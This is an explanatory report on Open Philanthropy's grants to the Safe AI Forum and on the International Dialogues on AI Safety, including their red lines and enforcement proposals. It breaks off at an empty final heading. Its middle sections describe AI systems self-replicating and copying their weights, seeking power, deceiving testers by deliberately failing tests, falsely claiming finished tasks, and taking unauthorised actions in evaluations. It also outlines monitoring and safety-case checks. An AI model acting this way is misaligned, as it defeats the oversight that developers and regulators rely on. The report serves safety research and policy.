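# Open Philanthropy's Funding of the Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

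## The grants, the organisers and the reasons for funding

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are invitation-only meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence. At the end of a meeting, the participants sign a joint consensus statement, which does not bind any government or company. The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US non-profit, runs the series.

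SAIF's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to SAIF, together worth $1,167,513. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the organisation advises on grants but does not control the money, which comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Berger put Open Philanthropy's giving at more than $750 million a year, so the SAIF grants came to less than 0.16% of one year's total, though they were large for a project that had started only in 2023.

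Most accounts of the grants and the meetings come from the funder, the organisers or people who have worked with them, so the source of each claim matters.

### From a project at FAR.AI to a separate charity

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit in Berkeley, California, organised the Ditchley meeting in partnership with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which holds conferences at the house. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, convened the meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR.AI wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that the meeting aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, contribute to talks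 between governments, and lay the groundwork for more cooperation.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on that first event and then founded SAIF, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page on FAR.AI's website. SAIF was not a separate legal entity, and FAR.AI became its fiscal sponsor. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and manages money for a project, which lets donors give before the founders have set up a charity and obtained tax-exempt status.

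The same web page dates SAIF's departure from FAR.AI to the second half of 2024, but FAR.AI announced on 1 May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), that the move was complete. The dates probably mark different stages of one process, since SAIF first obtained 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status for charities, and the two teams then transferred its activities. Grant records fit that order, as one donor made two grants to SAIF in 2024 and paid the first to FAR.AI and the second to SAIF's own legal entity, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute.

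The two organisations remain close. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity. SAIF has also taken on work beyond the dialogues, including research on AI governance, advice to other non-profits and workshops. *Safe AI Forum*, a project description for the MATS fellowship programme in AI safety research, lists how Chinese and Western institutions might recognise each other's safety tests as one of its topics.

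### The known grants

Open Philanthropy published very little about what its money was for. Its *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* gives the purpose as supporting SAIF's "work on AI policy" and does not mention the dialogues or China. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the same sum as a single award, dated December 2023. Neither listing divides the amount between the two grants, so the second may have been made after December 2023, the date now given for both.

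The next funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It supported SAIF twice in 2024. The first grant, $580,000, came through the fund's regular round, for which organisations apply. The second, $500,000, came from a committee described in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. Tallinn, two advisers and a handful of anonymous voters choose recipients themselves and do not take applications.

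The third known funder is the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large Californian foundation that funds work in many fields besides AI. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records a twelve-month grant in 2025 and a smaller twelve-month grant in 2026.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Recipient of the payment | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (two grants) | December 2023 | $1,167,513 | Not given | Operating expenses; "work on AI policy" |
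| Survival and Flourishing Fund, regular round | 2024 | $580,000 | FAR.AI | General support of SAIF |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Initiative Committee | 2024 | $500,000 | SAIF | General support of IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | SAIF | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | SAIF | Core support for IDAIS |

These awards total $2,697,513, of which Open Philanthropy gave about 43%, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 40% and Packard 17%. Open Philanthropy's share was larger earlier on: it gave all of the known money awarded to SAIF in 2023, and 52% of the known money awarded up to the end of 2024, by which time three of the dialogues had taken place.

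The percentages are only a rough guide. Of the awards, $950,000 was specifically for the dialogues, while the rest was for SAIF as a whole. The percentages also leave out help in kind, such as a host's venue. Some of Open Philanthropy's other money may have reached the dialogues indirectly. In April 2024, while FAR.AI still housed SAIF, Open Philanthropy awarded FAR.AI $1.8 million over two years for a programme of events and outreach, as recorded in *FAR AI — AI Field Building*. If any of that paid for staff or services that SAIF shared, the true share is higher than 43%.

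Coefficient Giving has made no known later grant to SAIF. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the grantmaker does not publish all of its AI safety grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* tallied the field's funding from public listings but could not put a figure on the unpublished part. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists nothing for SAIF in its 2025 or 2026 rounds, although it warns that recent recommendations may be missing. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, joined Tallinn as a named funder in the 2026 round, which gives him a second way to support groups of this kind.

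### Who paid for the first meeting

The December 2023 date is after the Ditchley meeting, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release of 31 October, placed "earlier this month". On the published dates, Open Philanthropy's grants to SAIF came after the first dialogue, so it would be wrong to say that they made it happen. They could have covered bills left over from it, but nothing in their stated purpose suggests this.

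Open Philanthropy was, however, already funding the organiser, FAR.AI. It awarded FAR.AI $625,000 in general support in December 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, and another $460,000 in 2023. Recipients may spend general support as they see fit, so some of this money may have gone on Ditchley, but the same is true of other donors' money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $3.6 million in general support for FAR.AI over its two 2023 rounds, more than three times the total of those two Open Philanthropy grants. Open Philanthropy also gave FAR.AI $166,500 for a two-day workshop in 2023, but that was an alignment workshop held before NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and was unrelated to Ditchley.

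The record shows only that Open Philanthropy funded the organisation that ran the first dialogue, before the dialogue took place, and then funded the team that turned it into a series. It is not known who paid for the rooms and flights in October 2023.

### The funder's reasons and the Pugwash comparison

The closest thing to a public rationale is half a sentence in Open Philanthropy's annual review of March 2024, where Berger listed the first dialogue among the 2023 AI policy events to which its grantees had contributed. He described it as bringing US and Chinese scientists together "to lay the foundations for future cooperation on AI risk", in the manner of the Pugwash Conferences. He did not mention the SAIF grants or explain why this project deserved them.

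Any other reasons have to be inferred from Open Philanthropy's general approach. Berger wrote that it looks for causes that are important, neglected by other donors and open to progress, and that it is willing to back long shots. A meeting between scientists from two rival powers, about a risk that few foundations were then addressing, fits that description well. The timing also fits, because the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to work on catastrophic risks, had collapsed in late 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Berger reported that the collapse left stronger projects in need of money, and that Open Philanthropy resumed new commitments in the area early in 2023.

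Pugwash is a more telling reference than its brevity suggests. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, first in 1957 in the Nova Scotian village that gave them their name. Two years earlier Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The conferences became a model of Track II dialogue, meaning talks on a matter between states held by people who do not represent their governments. (Track I is official diplomacy.)

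Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing the partial ban on nuclear tests, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The article is a sympathetic source, since it compares Pugwash with IDAIS and Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice dialogue. Pugwash also shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder Joseph Rotblat, which shows that people with no stake in AI thought the conferences had mattered. Even so, governments negotiated those treaties and had their own reasons for wanting them, and the scientists' influence is hard to separate from other causes.

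The comparison with Pugwash describes the method well. In both cases eminent scientists from rival powers met privately and without a mandate, relying on technical knowledge that their governments needed. The imbalance between the two sides is also similar. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and the same is probably true of Chinese participants now.

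Berger's comparison with Pugwash is much weaker as a forecast. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before Pugwash began, whereas experts still disagree about how likely the extreme AI risks are. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could commit to limiting them, but private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so scientists who persuade a ministry must still persuade the companies. A training run in a data centre also leaves far fewer traces for other countries to detect than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash meeting, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came fifteen years after it, which is a long time in AI. Berger drew the parallel in late March 2024, five months after the first dialogue and about two weeks after the second, so it can only have been an expression of hope.

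### The case for safety dialogues

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a much fuller argument on 31 October 2023, the same day as CHAI's press release. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) sets out the benefits and dangers of such meetings and advises organisers on how to run them. Heide, then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had just helped to develop the Ditchley meeting and went on to lead the organisation that Open Philanthropy funded. The institute has itself received Open Philanthropy money. The report is therefore a good guide to the organisers' aims and may well resemble the funder's thinking, but it is not an independent assessment, and Open Philanthropy has not adopted it as its reasoning.

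Guest and colleagues had in mind meetings about catastrophic risks from "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The participants would be mostly technical, come from at least the US and China, and not officially represent their governments. Guest and colleagues chose these two countries because both are leaders in building powerful systems and because relations between them are so strained that they are unlikely to cooperate without help. They kept the subject narrow so that participants would have time to get beyond generalities.

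They expected two main benefits. Participants would leave more concerned and better informed about AI safety, and would make better decisions at home. The meetings could also be a step towards treaties or an international regulator, which need a degree of trust that did not yet exist. A published statement, unlike private talks, would also give public evidence that experts in both countries are worried. If each side holds back on safety measures because it assumes the other will not reciprocate, that evidence weakens the excuse. This last argument is the most specific of the three and perhaps the most persuasive, though it depends on governments and companies caring what the experts have signed. The claim that networks of experts can help states cooperate at all was based on research into nuclear arms control, the same precedent that Berger invoked.

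The report describes several ways a dialogue could do harm. Talk of powerful AI might leave participants more excited by its potential than worried by its dangers, especially if the conversation turned to military uses. Attending might hurt the people who care most about safety, if colleagues saw them as consorting with an adversary or officials took the meeting for an unauthorised attempt at foreign policy. Participants might also share technical insights into building stronger systems, which could speed up the race and give more people dangerous knowledge. Fear of this could lead employers to keep their staff away. To reduce these risks, the report suggests keeping discussion conceptual, barring the exchange of technical specifics, and inviting people from third countries so that the event looks less like a meeting of two rivals.

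Much of the report's practical advice concerns trust. Organisers should encourage participants to work on technical questions together and avoid the feel of a negotiation. They should keep confidential who said what, and perhaps who attended. They should also make sure participants understand how little influence the others may have over their own institutions, so that nobody feels betrayed when someone's employer does the opposite of what that person argued for. The report also recommends working groups for when the full meeting is stuck, and translators or shared glossaries of technical terms. Its suggested topics include licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and the tracking of large computing clusters.

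IDAIS has followed some of these proposals but not others. Scientists from Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe joined the Americans and Chinese at Ditchley, and the participants published a statement. But signing a joint text involves some negotiation over wording, even when the mood is collaborative. The proposal for a neutral venue suggested somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland, but the organisers have met in China and Western Europe instead.

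Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute, made a similar argument the following summer in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024). It argued that direct exchange between scientists can take some of the politics out of AI safety and build a common understanding of the science while official cooperation is under strain. This supports the theory behind the grants but does not show that these particular meetings had that effect.

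In their 2023 advice, Guest and colleagues urged organisers to find non-partisan money, so that neither side would see the dialogue as working for the other. None of SAIF's known funders is a government, which helps. But all of the known money comes from private Western donors, most of it from American technology fortunes. Berger acknowledged in the same annual review that some people already thought Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate on AI risk, and wrote that it was trying to bring in other donors. Packard's arrival in 2025 widened SAIF's base a little, but SAIF still has no known Chinese funder, which would matter most to a sceptic in Beijing.

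## Ditchley 2023 and Beijing 2024: from a general warning to five red lines

### Ditchley, October 2023

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley from 18 to 20 October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) gives those dates, and they fit CHAI's press release. The IDAIS website has "October 31st" above its entry for Ditchley, but that is the date of the announcement. Some accounts wrongly place the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The two country houses have similar names, and some of the Chinese signatories went to both events.

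Two of the four conveners, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, worked in North America. The other two, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, led institutes at Tsinghua, and Zhang was formerly president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. The wider group was less balanced. More than 20 people attended, according to Tsinghua, but only some signed the statement. Of the 19 names CHAI published, four were people with posts in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute. Most of the rest were academics in North America and Britain, and no one from a leading AI company signed.

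The organisers released the statement on the eve of the summit, when ministers and reporters already had extreme risks on their minds. That gave it an audience but almost no time to affect what governments agreed. On 1 November the UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the US and China, joined the European Union in recognising the risks of the most advanced AI and the need to work together on them. Beijing had also taken a public position by then. As Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #4*, reported, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, the day the dialogue opened, and it included a call for AI to remain under human control. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Its chief executive later signed an IDAIS statement himself, so it is not a detached observer.)

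The Ditchley signatories wrote that AI may "pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They feared misuse by malicious people and loss of human control, and added that even systems that work as intended could weaken existing institutions.

They wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and modified versions. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent security and safety audits. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are more demanding than they look, because a wrong one would show that a developer did not understand its own system. Concordia AI pointed out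 that China already had registration and security reviews for algorithms, though these did not focus on the dangers that the scientists had in mind.

The boldest request was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The signatories did not define safety research, so a company could have gone some way towards the target by relabelling existing work. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang wrote with 22 others, made nearly the same request that month, including the one-third figure.

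The statement also called for "clear red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately. Developers would have to satisfy regulators beforehand that their systems would not cross these lines. However, once a developer has published a model, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. The signatories also did not name any red lines, which was a larger gap.

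### Beijing, March 2024

The second dialogue filled that gap. SAIF held it in partnership with BAAI on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists discussed safety research and possible forms of regulation and agreed on a statement on the first day, then met officials and chief executives on the second.

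All four Ditchley conveners signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined them. The Chinese side was much larger this time, with 13 of the 24 signatories. Four of the 13 came from business:

- Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, which develops large language models
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok
- Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, an AI security start-up
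- Edward Tian (Tian Suning), an investor and chairman of the software company AsiaInfo

Other signatories had links to the Chinese state. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Yi Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. The founding chairman, current chairman and director of BAAI, which has government backing, also signed. Several more signatories came from Tsinghua and Peking University, both public. None of them signed on behalf of the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* mentions British government officials among the signatories, but the published list includes none.

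Concordia AI considered the signatures from Zhipu and ByteDance notable because neither signatory had previously voiced much concern about such risks, but stressed that the statement did not commit either company to anything. No one from a leading Western AI company signed, so a Chinese official could take the statement as evidence that Western scientists were worried, but not that the Western firms building the most powerful systems were.

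### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which the signatories described as a list to build on. The lines are worded differently, which matters for enforcement. Those on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is "able to" do, so a system could cross them without doing any harm. The line on power seeking covers a system's actions, and the one on weapons covers how much a system helps people develop them.

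**Autonomous replication or improvement.** The signatories said AI systems should not be able to reproduce or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A model would clearly cross this line if it moved its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) to a rented server and began running there unasked, or if it trained a stronger successor without permission.

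Under the red line on **power seeking**, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". A system that secretly gave itself administrator rights, or hid money for its own later use, would clearly violate this. But an AI agent that someone hires to expand a business also gains influence, legitimately. The red line therefore depends on what "unduly" means, and the signatories did not say whether the test is the law, the owner's instructions or some wider public interest.

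**Assisting weapon development.** No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Testers have to compare what people can do with and without the system, and the result depends on who those people are and what else they can consult. Help that is trivial to a trained chemist may be a large gain for a novice. Russell and eight other members of a council on AI similarly argue in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) that advice on such weapons is hard to define because its value depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The red line also covers violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. This part is clearer because the treaties already define what they ban, although they bind states, not software.

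**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks "autonomously" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This covers a system that breaks into a bank and empties accounts without human direction, but not one that helps a criminal who directs each step, however great the damage. The signatories did not say how large a loss counts as serious, or how to measure equivalent harm, such as a hospital losing a day of work. Companies use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own defences, so the line, read literally, also rules out some useful security tools.

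**Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other four lines. Ordinary falsehoods do not count. The obvious case is a model that deliberately fails a test of whether it can copy itself, then later does so. This line protects the tests that the other lines depend on, but it is also the hardest to check because testers cannot see a deception that succeeds.

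In their World Economic Forum article, Russell and his colleagues wrote that a good red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. The Beijing lines mostly meet the last two conditions but are weak on clarity. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, as saying there was "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines. However, the organisers had chosen the guests, and vague words like "unduly" make agreement easier.

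Zeng, Guan and colleagues, one of whom had signed the list, later criticised it in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They called it "somewhat ad hoc" and said it lacked a theory to explain why these five lines belonged together. They proposed four lines of their own. Three of these cover the Beijing five: AI must not bypass human oversight, rewrite the rules that govern infrastructure, or conduct independent research that does not benefit humanity. The fourth, which the Beijing list left out, is that AI must not help anyone surveil, control or manipulate whole populations without their consent. These four lines are no more precise than the Beijing five, and Zeng, Guan and colleagues admitted that terms such as "critical decisions" still needed definitions.

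### Testing the replication line

Published tests already disagree about which models have crossed the first line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that systems built on two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had copied themselves without human help. The researchers said they had followed the methodology of OpenAI and Google, which had given their own, stronger models the lowest risk rating for replication.

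Starting a second copy on a machine that an AI system already controls is far easier than escaping from a guarded server and surviving on the internet. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, covers the harder case. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping the copies running without people regaining control. None of the seven models in the first round could do all of this. Given ten attempts, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the 20 types of task, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest versions.

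According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power by the third quarter of 2025 but still struggled to install themselves elsewhere and stay there. In tests published in May 2026, however, newer models broke into other computers, copied their weights onto them and launched working copies of themselves.

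AISI cautioned that even a perfect score on its test would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. A low score can also mislead. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

The regulator would therefore have to settle several things before testing, including which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how realistic the obstacles are. It would also have to decide whether "able to" means what the model has the skill to do or what it can do with its developer's defences in place. If skill is enough, the May 2026 results seem to cross the red line, even though people set up and approved the experiment. If the defences count, the regulator must inspect both the model and the company's security, and do so again whenever either changes.

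### Whether AI-written code crosses the line

The part of the same red line about improvement raises a more immediate question, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, including some of the code used to build the next generation of models, which are new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

On an ordinary reading, this does not cross the line. People at the labs still decide which models to train, provide the computing power and choose what to release, so they approve the work and assist in it. But this reading becomes harder to defend as people check less of what they approve. An engineer may accept thousands of lines of code after a glance, or sign off on a month's work by a team of AI agents.

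Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), including four people from SAIF, acknowledged the problem in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, writing that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". On their definition, AI agents do most of a lab's research and engineering once giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The share of code that AI writes is only a rough guide to this, since people may still choose the experiments and judge the results. The group also wanted developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, which would make approval more meaningful.

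The word "assistance" creates a different problem. The signatories asked for both approval and assistance, so a company that authorised a fully automated training process would, strictly speaking, cross the line even if its managers knew exactly what they were authorising.

Some AI researchers doubt that better drafting would solve all this. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the group split over whether red lines were a good response. One participant argued that the more concrete a line becomes, the less well it captures the intended danger. Another called checking compliance "a nightmare". Several preferred mandatory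 reporting over fixed limits. The sample was small and not random, but it included people who would have to work under such a rule.

The Beijing text doesn't specify which decisions a person must make, such as starting a large training run or changing a model's goals, or how much that person must understand, and a usable version of the line would probably have to specify both.

### Keeping systems behind the lines

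The signatories proposed ways to stop systems from crossing the lines. Each country would register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, which would let its government see the most advanced systems and restrict dangerous ones. National rules would follow common global standards, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Unlike Ditchley's shutdown rule, this gave governments a commercial reason to comply, but it assumed that the US and China would let outsiders judge their laws.

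Developers would have to show through rigorous testing, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories also wanted scientists to turn the lines into practical tests before any system came close to crossing them, and they repeated the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety.

### The officials and the first reactions

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but the organisers did not name or quote any of them or identify their ministries. The organisers could easily have described polite interest in a proposal from eminent guests the same way. The one executive they named, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, did not sign the statement.

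The Financial Times also reported in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* that Chinese officials took part, and called their presence a signal of "tacit official endorsement". The endorsement was the newspaper's interpretation, so the article is better evidence that the officials attended than of what they thought. On 24 March Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at the Bletchley summit, gave a speech on AI governance at a forum in Beijing. Concordia AI found no new official position in the speech.

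Two Chinese signatories did speak out that month. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who is influential in AI policy, suggested that countries agree on "bottom lines" for AI safety, much as they have common rules for civil aviation. HongJiang Zhang called for AI developers to avoid certain red lines and to spend at least 10 or 15% of their research budgets on safety. Concordia AI thought these were probably the strongest public statements either man had made on the subject. Zhang's figure was still less than half the one-third share he had endorsed at both dialogues.

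## Venice 2024, Shanghai 2025 and London 2026: how the red lines might be enforced

The Beijing signatories had listed what AI systems must never do, but said much less about who would check compliance. SAIF held the third dialogue from 5 to 8 September 2024 in Venice, at the Casa dei Tre Oci, which belongs to the co-host, the Berggruen Institute. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants concentrated on ways to enforce the Beijing red lines.

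On the second day they presented their statement to policymakers and other experts. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), an account from Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, names three of them: Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that writes European technical standards for AI.

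All three are also among the 31 signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For the first time, the list included someone from a leading Western AI company, Sam Bowman of Anthropic. It also included an official from Singapore's government agency for digital technology. Five of the 31, however, worked for SAIF or FAR.AI.

### What "global public good" means

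The Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good because a disaster that began in one country could harm people everywhere, so preventing it would benefit everyone. In economics, a public good, such as street lighting, is hard to exclude anyone from, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. The benefits of a global public good cross borders, as those of eradicating smallpox did.

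If they are right, companies and countries will tend to spend too little on safety, because each pays for its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rivals. That is a reason for public money and binding rules. It also means that a government gains when a rival's systems become safer, so the signatories asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over what AI can do. Geoffrey Hinton made the same point in Shanghai the following summer. He expected any country that found a way to stop AI from taking over to share it happily (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*).

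The label does not fit every kind of safety work. Anyone can copy a published method for keeping a system under control, but a company that guards its models against theft mainly protects itself. Some safety research also makes AI more useful, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product and possibly a better weapon. A carve-out would therefore need a rule about what to share with a rival, which the signatories did not propose. Careful developers also cannot make up for one reckless developer by spending more on safety, which is a reason to want common rules as well as shared research.

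The phrase has a further meaning in Chinese debate. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre that Fu Ying headed at the time of the Venice meeting, presents it as China's position and links it to the argument that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risks. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Premier Li Qiang called in July 2025 for AI itself to be an "international public good" and promised support for developing countries. Sharing AI widely is a different aim from preventing disasters, and could make prevention harder if it gives more people access to powerful models. Western and Chinese participants could therefore agree on the phrase while having different aims.

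### Emergency preparedness agreements and institutions

The first of the three Venice proposals, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is that each state develop an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures. These would include registering models, requiring developers to disclose information about them, and setting tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that trigger a response. The authorities would also report incidents and prepare a global contingency plan for severe ones.

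If a model copied itself onto rented servers in three countries, under such a plan the first authority to notice would alert the other two. All three would already know whom to call at the cloud companies and who could order a shutdown, so officials would not have to work this out while the copies spread.

Over time the body could also set standards for checking compliance and help enforce them, for instance by making market access depend on meeting global standards, an idea carried over from Beijing. The signatories considered this a first step and ultimately wanted an international regime that would prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

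They left most of the institutional design to others. They did not say which states would have to join, how the body would make decisions, who would pay for it or whether its inspectors could enter a data centre. They gave no examples of tripwires and did not mention military systems. They praised the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up after the Bletchley summit, but described their work as testing, research and standards, whereas an emergency authority would also need the power to give orders.

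No such body existed two years later. In October 2026, Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that scientists were still asking for one. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) adds that the scientists wanted the body to record every failure to control or contain an AI system. By then, several advanced models had escaped from isolated environments and compromised outside infrastructure.

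### The safety assurance framework

Under the second proposal, developers of the most advanced AI would have to show the authorities in their own country that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross red lines such as the five from Beijing. The Beijing signatories had listed rigorous testing as one way to show this. In Venice they concluded that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced model is safe.

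The framework therefore adds early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Some companies already had similar voluntary policies, often called responsible scaling policies, which require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable. The signatories wanted to make these policies consistent with one another and have governments require the main steps.

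For example, a government might set the threshold for the replication red line at a model that can obtain its own weights and rent a server, even if it cannot yet keep a copy running. A developer would then go through the framework roughly as follows.

1. **Testing.** The developer tests the model regularly for dangerous abilities. Before release, outside auditors check the results, with enough access to the company's staff, systems and records to verify what it claims. If the model is below the threshold, it needs only limited testing and evaluation.
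2. **The safety case.** If the model is above the threshold, it has not failed, but the developer must now submit a safety case, defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For replication, the developer might estimate how often the model could get past the locks on its weights, how often monitoring would miss the attempt, and how likely both are to fail together. For a sufficiently advanced system it would also have to describe its own organisation, including whether staff have an incentive to rush a release and who answers for mistakes.
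3. **Approval.** The government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. If they are not convinced, for example because one stolen password would defeat both defences, the model stays where it is.
4. **Monitoring after release.** Automated checks look for dangerous behaviour, a central database collects incidents, and someone reports where critical systems have come to rely on the model. Other checks test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. If the developer assumed that the model could not spend money and a customer connects it to a bank account, the check should shut it down safely. A model can therefore pass before release and fail months later without having changed at all.

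The signatories also suggested giving engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like that of doctors or lawyers. Such a duty might help an employee who objects to a weak safety case, but only if the law also protected the employee's job.

The statement is inconsistent about when the developer must submit the safety case. Its opening summary requires one before a model is deployed, but a later passage lets governments require approval before further training. The summary in Tsinghua AIR's official Chinese translation does not mention deployment there. The difference matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites an AISI report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber evaluations. The actions caused no known harm, but approval just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

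Quantifying safety is harder still. The signatories pointed out that other safety-critical engineering disciplines do it routinely, but aircraft engineers have long records of how parts fail, and nobody has comparable records for a new AI model that may behave differently in each setting. The signatories did not say what probability of crossing a red line would be acceptable or who would choose the independent experts. That choice matters a great deal because experts disagree widely about AI risk.

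Models with openly published weights are a further difficulty, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's monitoring or remove the check that is supposed to shut it down. Nearly all the assurance would therefore have to come before release.

Governments would also have to agree on the thresholds, or at least recognise each other's. Otherwise a company could look for the country with the easiest test. The signatories asked states to make their frameworks comparable but did not propose thresholds. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, proposed some in July 2025. Their framework sets early-warning indicators and red lines for several dangers, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception, and an accompanying technical report assesses 18 models against them.

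### Independent research on safety and verification

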